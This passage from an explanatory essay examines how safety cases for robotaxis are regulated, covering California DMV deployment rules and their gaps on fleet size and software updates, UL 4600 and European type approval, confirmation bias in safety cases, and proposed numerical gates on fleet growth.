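Waymo doesn't claim that TÜV SÜD tested its cars, repeated its simulations or judged the risk acceptable. The audit is therefore weak evidence that the cars can handle closed lanes, and the closed-lane entries don't contradict it. Waymo has published only a summary of the findings, so readers can't see what the auditors criticised or how they chose whom to interview.

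### What California requires

A company that wants to test or deploy driverless cars in California must give the DMV a comprehensive description of its safety case. The DMV requires evidence on functional safety (the effects of broken parts), safety of the intended function (the limits of parts that work as designed), artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The description must also address 14 core elements, or justify leaving one out. These elements include the use case, the operational design domain (ODD), testing, remote operations, maintenance, incident response and misuse by passengers.

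California DMV prescribes no single technical standard, because it found that none covers automated driving as a whole. The company has to explain which standards and methods it used, but it doesn't have to hand over all its evidence, which may be highly technical and bulky. In its reasons for the rules, the DMV asks instead for an account of how the evidence supports the safety case. This keeps the review manageable for a small team, but it lets the company choose what the reviewers read first.

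The department has 30 business days to say whether an application for commercial service is incomplete. Once the application is complete, the department has another 30 to point out deficiencies. It may consult outside experts and ask for more information. It approves the application if the testing convinces it that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury".

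Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, points out that the rules don't define unreasonable risk. Companies worried that outside experts might leak their secrets, and the department answered that contracts would bind the experts to confidentiality. The deployment rules don't require anyone to publish the description, so the public will normally see a permit without the argument behind it. For instance, after the department approved Waymo's expansion in November 2025, Waymo attached the approval letter and a statement and map of the new area to a public filing.

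The rules also set minimum test distances. A company with ordinary cars must drive 50,000 miles with a test driver and then another 50,000 without one before it can offer driverless service. Operators of heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles in each phase, and up to 400,000 of those can be in other states.

These distances are too short to prove much about injuries. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. Even a dangerous fleet would have a good chance of passing. Driving these distances can still reveal frequent faults and ensures that a company has some experience of the roads it wants to use, but the safety case has to provide the rest of the evidence.

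### Growth without a new case

A permit for testing lasts two years, and to renew it the company must again submit a description of its safety case. A permit for commercial service has no expiry date. The company needs an amended permit, an updated safety case and usually 25,000 more test miles only if it makes one of seven changes listed by the California DMV: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, a new vehicle model, different operating days or hours, the removal of a restriction such as a ban on driving in fog, or an increase in top speed of more than 15 mph.

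The list doesn't include fleet size or software, so a company can grow from 500 cars to 5,000 in the same area, or replace its driving model, without a new review by the department. The original description may include an expected fleet size, but the rules don't make it a limit. Wuhan showed why fleet size matters. The software update that made Waymos pass school buses changed none of the seven items on the list.

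The speed rule also leaves a gap. A company could raise its top speed from 50 to 65 mph on roads it already uses. With half a second of delay and gentle braking, the car's stopping distance would grow from about 94 metres to 155, so a test showing that it recognises cones at 100 metres would no longer be enough.

The department can still reduce the size of a fleet after something goes wrong. It can also demand reports of every incident of a given type, with the software version, video and an explanation of the cause. If a company has misrepresented its safety information, the department can suspend its permit immediately.

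Reviewing every software update would be impractical, since some updates fix urgent faults. A better rule might require a new review when a fleet doubles in size, and a brief notice whenever an update changes how the car predicts or plans.

### UL 4600 and the rules in Europe

California's definition of a safety case takes the words "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" from UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write. UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case should address and calls for an independent assessment, but sets no threshold for acceptable crashes. Companies told the DMV that its requirement went further than the UL 4600 definition, but the DMV kept the requirement.

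US federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In 2021 Waymo proposed to NHTSA that companies begin by self-certifying a detailed safety case. European countries instead use type approval, in which a public authority examines a vehicle design before anyone may sell vehicles built to it.

| Rules | What they cover | Who judges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products in general | The company and an independent assessor | Voluntary; third edition published in 2023 |
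| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping on motorways | A national approval authority | In force since 2021 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless vehicles such as shuttles and robotaxis | A national approval authority | In force since 2022, at first only for small production runs |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Self-driving vehicles and the companies responsible for them | Government | Passed in 2024; government planned full operation for late 2027 |
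| California's deployment rules | Level 3 to 5 vehicles in public use | The DMV, with outside experts if it wants them | Adopted in April 2026 |

The UN's existing regulation stops at Level 3, so it doesn't cover robotaxis. The UN forum that writes vehicle rules has drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that also relies on a safety case. The forum had planned to vote on the draft in June 2026.

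*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 and the EU regulation both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties the comparison to the vehicle's ODD. The review also finds it unclear how either regulation deals with harms that accident statistics miss. For example, these statistics would miss a vehicle entering a closed lane without a collision, so a company might meet a crash target without ever having to account for the entry.

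British law sets a more demanding baseline. The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers, rather than average ones. In those principles, it will have to define that phrase in terms engineers can measure.

### Do safety cases only confirm what their authors believe?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop once they have enough. The reviewer then sees only what that person submitted. Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that safety cases are prone to this bias.

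In 2006 a British military patrol plane, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. An official review later found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

Robotaxi companies might make a similar assumption about hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo replies that publishing its method reduces the bias, since outsiders can object before they know the results. This helps, but publishing its targets too would help more. Without them, readers can't tell whether the company changed the threshold for failure after seeing the results.

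Independent review is a stronger safeguard if the reviewer chooses the evidence. An expert who reads only a company's description may not be able to tell whether it is accurate. To check how Waymo's cars handle closed lanes, the DMV's experts could pick 100 closures at random from the state's records and ask Waymo for the logs of every car that approached them. Waymo could not then select only good examples.

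Authors can also list defeaters before they see the test results, and assign someone outside the team to find more. Any defeater that nobody has ruled out stays in the document as an open doubt. The method misses defeaters that nobody thinks of, and few people would have listed a police traffic break. Waymo's high-severity criterion partly addresses this by tracking how often engineers discover new dangerous situations. If they keep finding new ones every week, the list is far from complete.

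Data from the road can also reopen a safety case after its approval. Under UL 4600, a safety performance indicator links a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds and someone has to reopen the case. For a claim about closed lanes, the threshold might be a single entry into one. This seems to me the best answer to Leveson, since traffic produces evidence that the safety case's author didn't select. It works only if the operator counts every event and cannot quietly raise the threshold afterwards.

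### Using indicators to control growth

An operator can apply the same idea before it expands by setting a result that its present fleet must achieve before it adds cars. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) makes a similar commitment in principle, that the company will enter new environments when its methods support a finding of readiness. Two of the 2025 criteria, predicted collision risk and impeded progress, also account for the planned scale of service.

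Fleet size changes what counts as good enough. Suppose 100 cars each meet a closed freeway lane every second night, so that the fleet meets 50 a night. The operator will tolerate no more than one entry every 20 nights across the whole fleet. A larger fleet meets more closures, so each car has to be more reliable, and the operator needs to show this before it adds the cars:

| Planned fleet | Highest tolerable rate of entry | Closures needed without an entry | Nights needed with the present 100 cars |
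|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 |
| 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 120 |
| 300 | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 | 180 |

Tripling the fleet requires three times as much evidence as keeping it the same size. A single entry during the first 60 nights would extend that period to about 95 nights, and the operator should find out why the entry happened before it resumes counting. One entry every 20 nights is also a lenient limit for people who work behind cones. A limit ten times stricter would require 600 nights before the operator could justify even its present 100 cars, so in practice the operator would have to rely partly on simulation and perception tests.

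When the service expands into a new area, closures there should be counted separately. Road crews may set out cones differently, and if the counts were combined, a thousand closures handled well in Phoenix could hide a poor record on the first fifty in a new city. A higher speed requires a new test of how far away the car recognises a closure. Adding cars can overload the remote assistants, so before each increase in fleet size the operator should check how long cars would wait if many requested help at once.

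No robotaxi operator appears to publish numerical gates of this kind. The driverless truck company Aurora has come closer by publishing the structure of its safety case. Before it began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025, it also told investors what percentage of the case for its first route it had completed. That percentage showed progress towards launch, but not what results the trucks had to achieve or what would make Aurora reduce the fleet.

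California will soon have to set at least one such gate. The DMV must lift Waymo's freeway ban once it is satisfied with the company's corrections, but the rules set no minimum number of closures the cars must handle first and no limit on failures. If the department published both numbers with its decision, other companies would know what to prove before putting driverless cars on a freeway.
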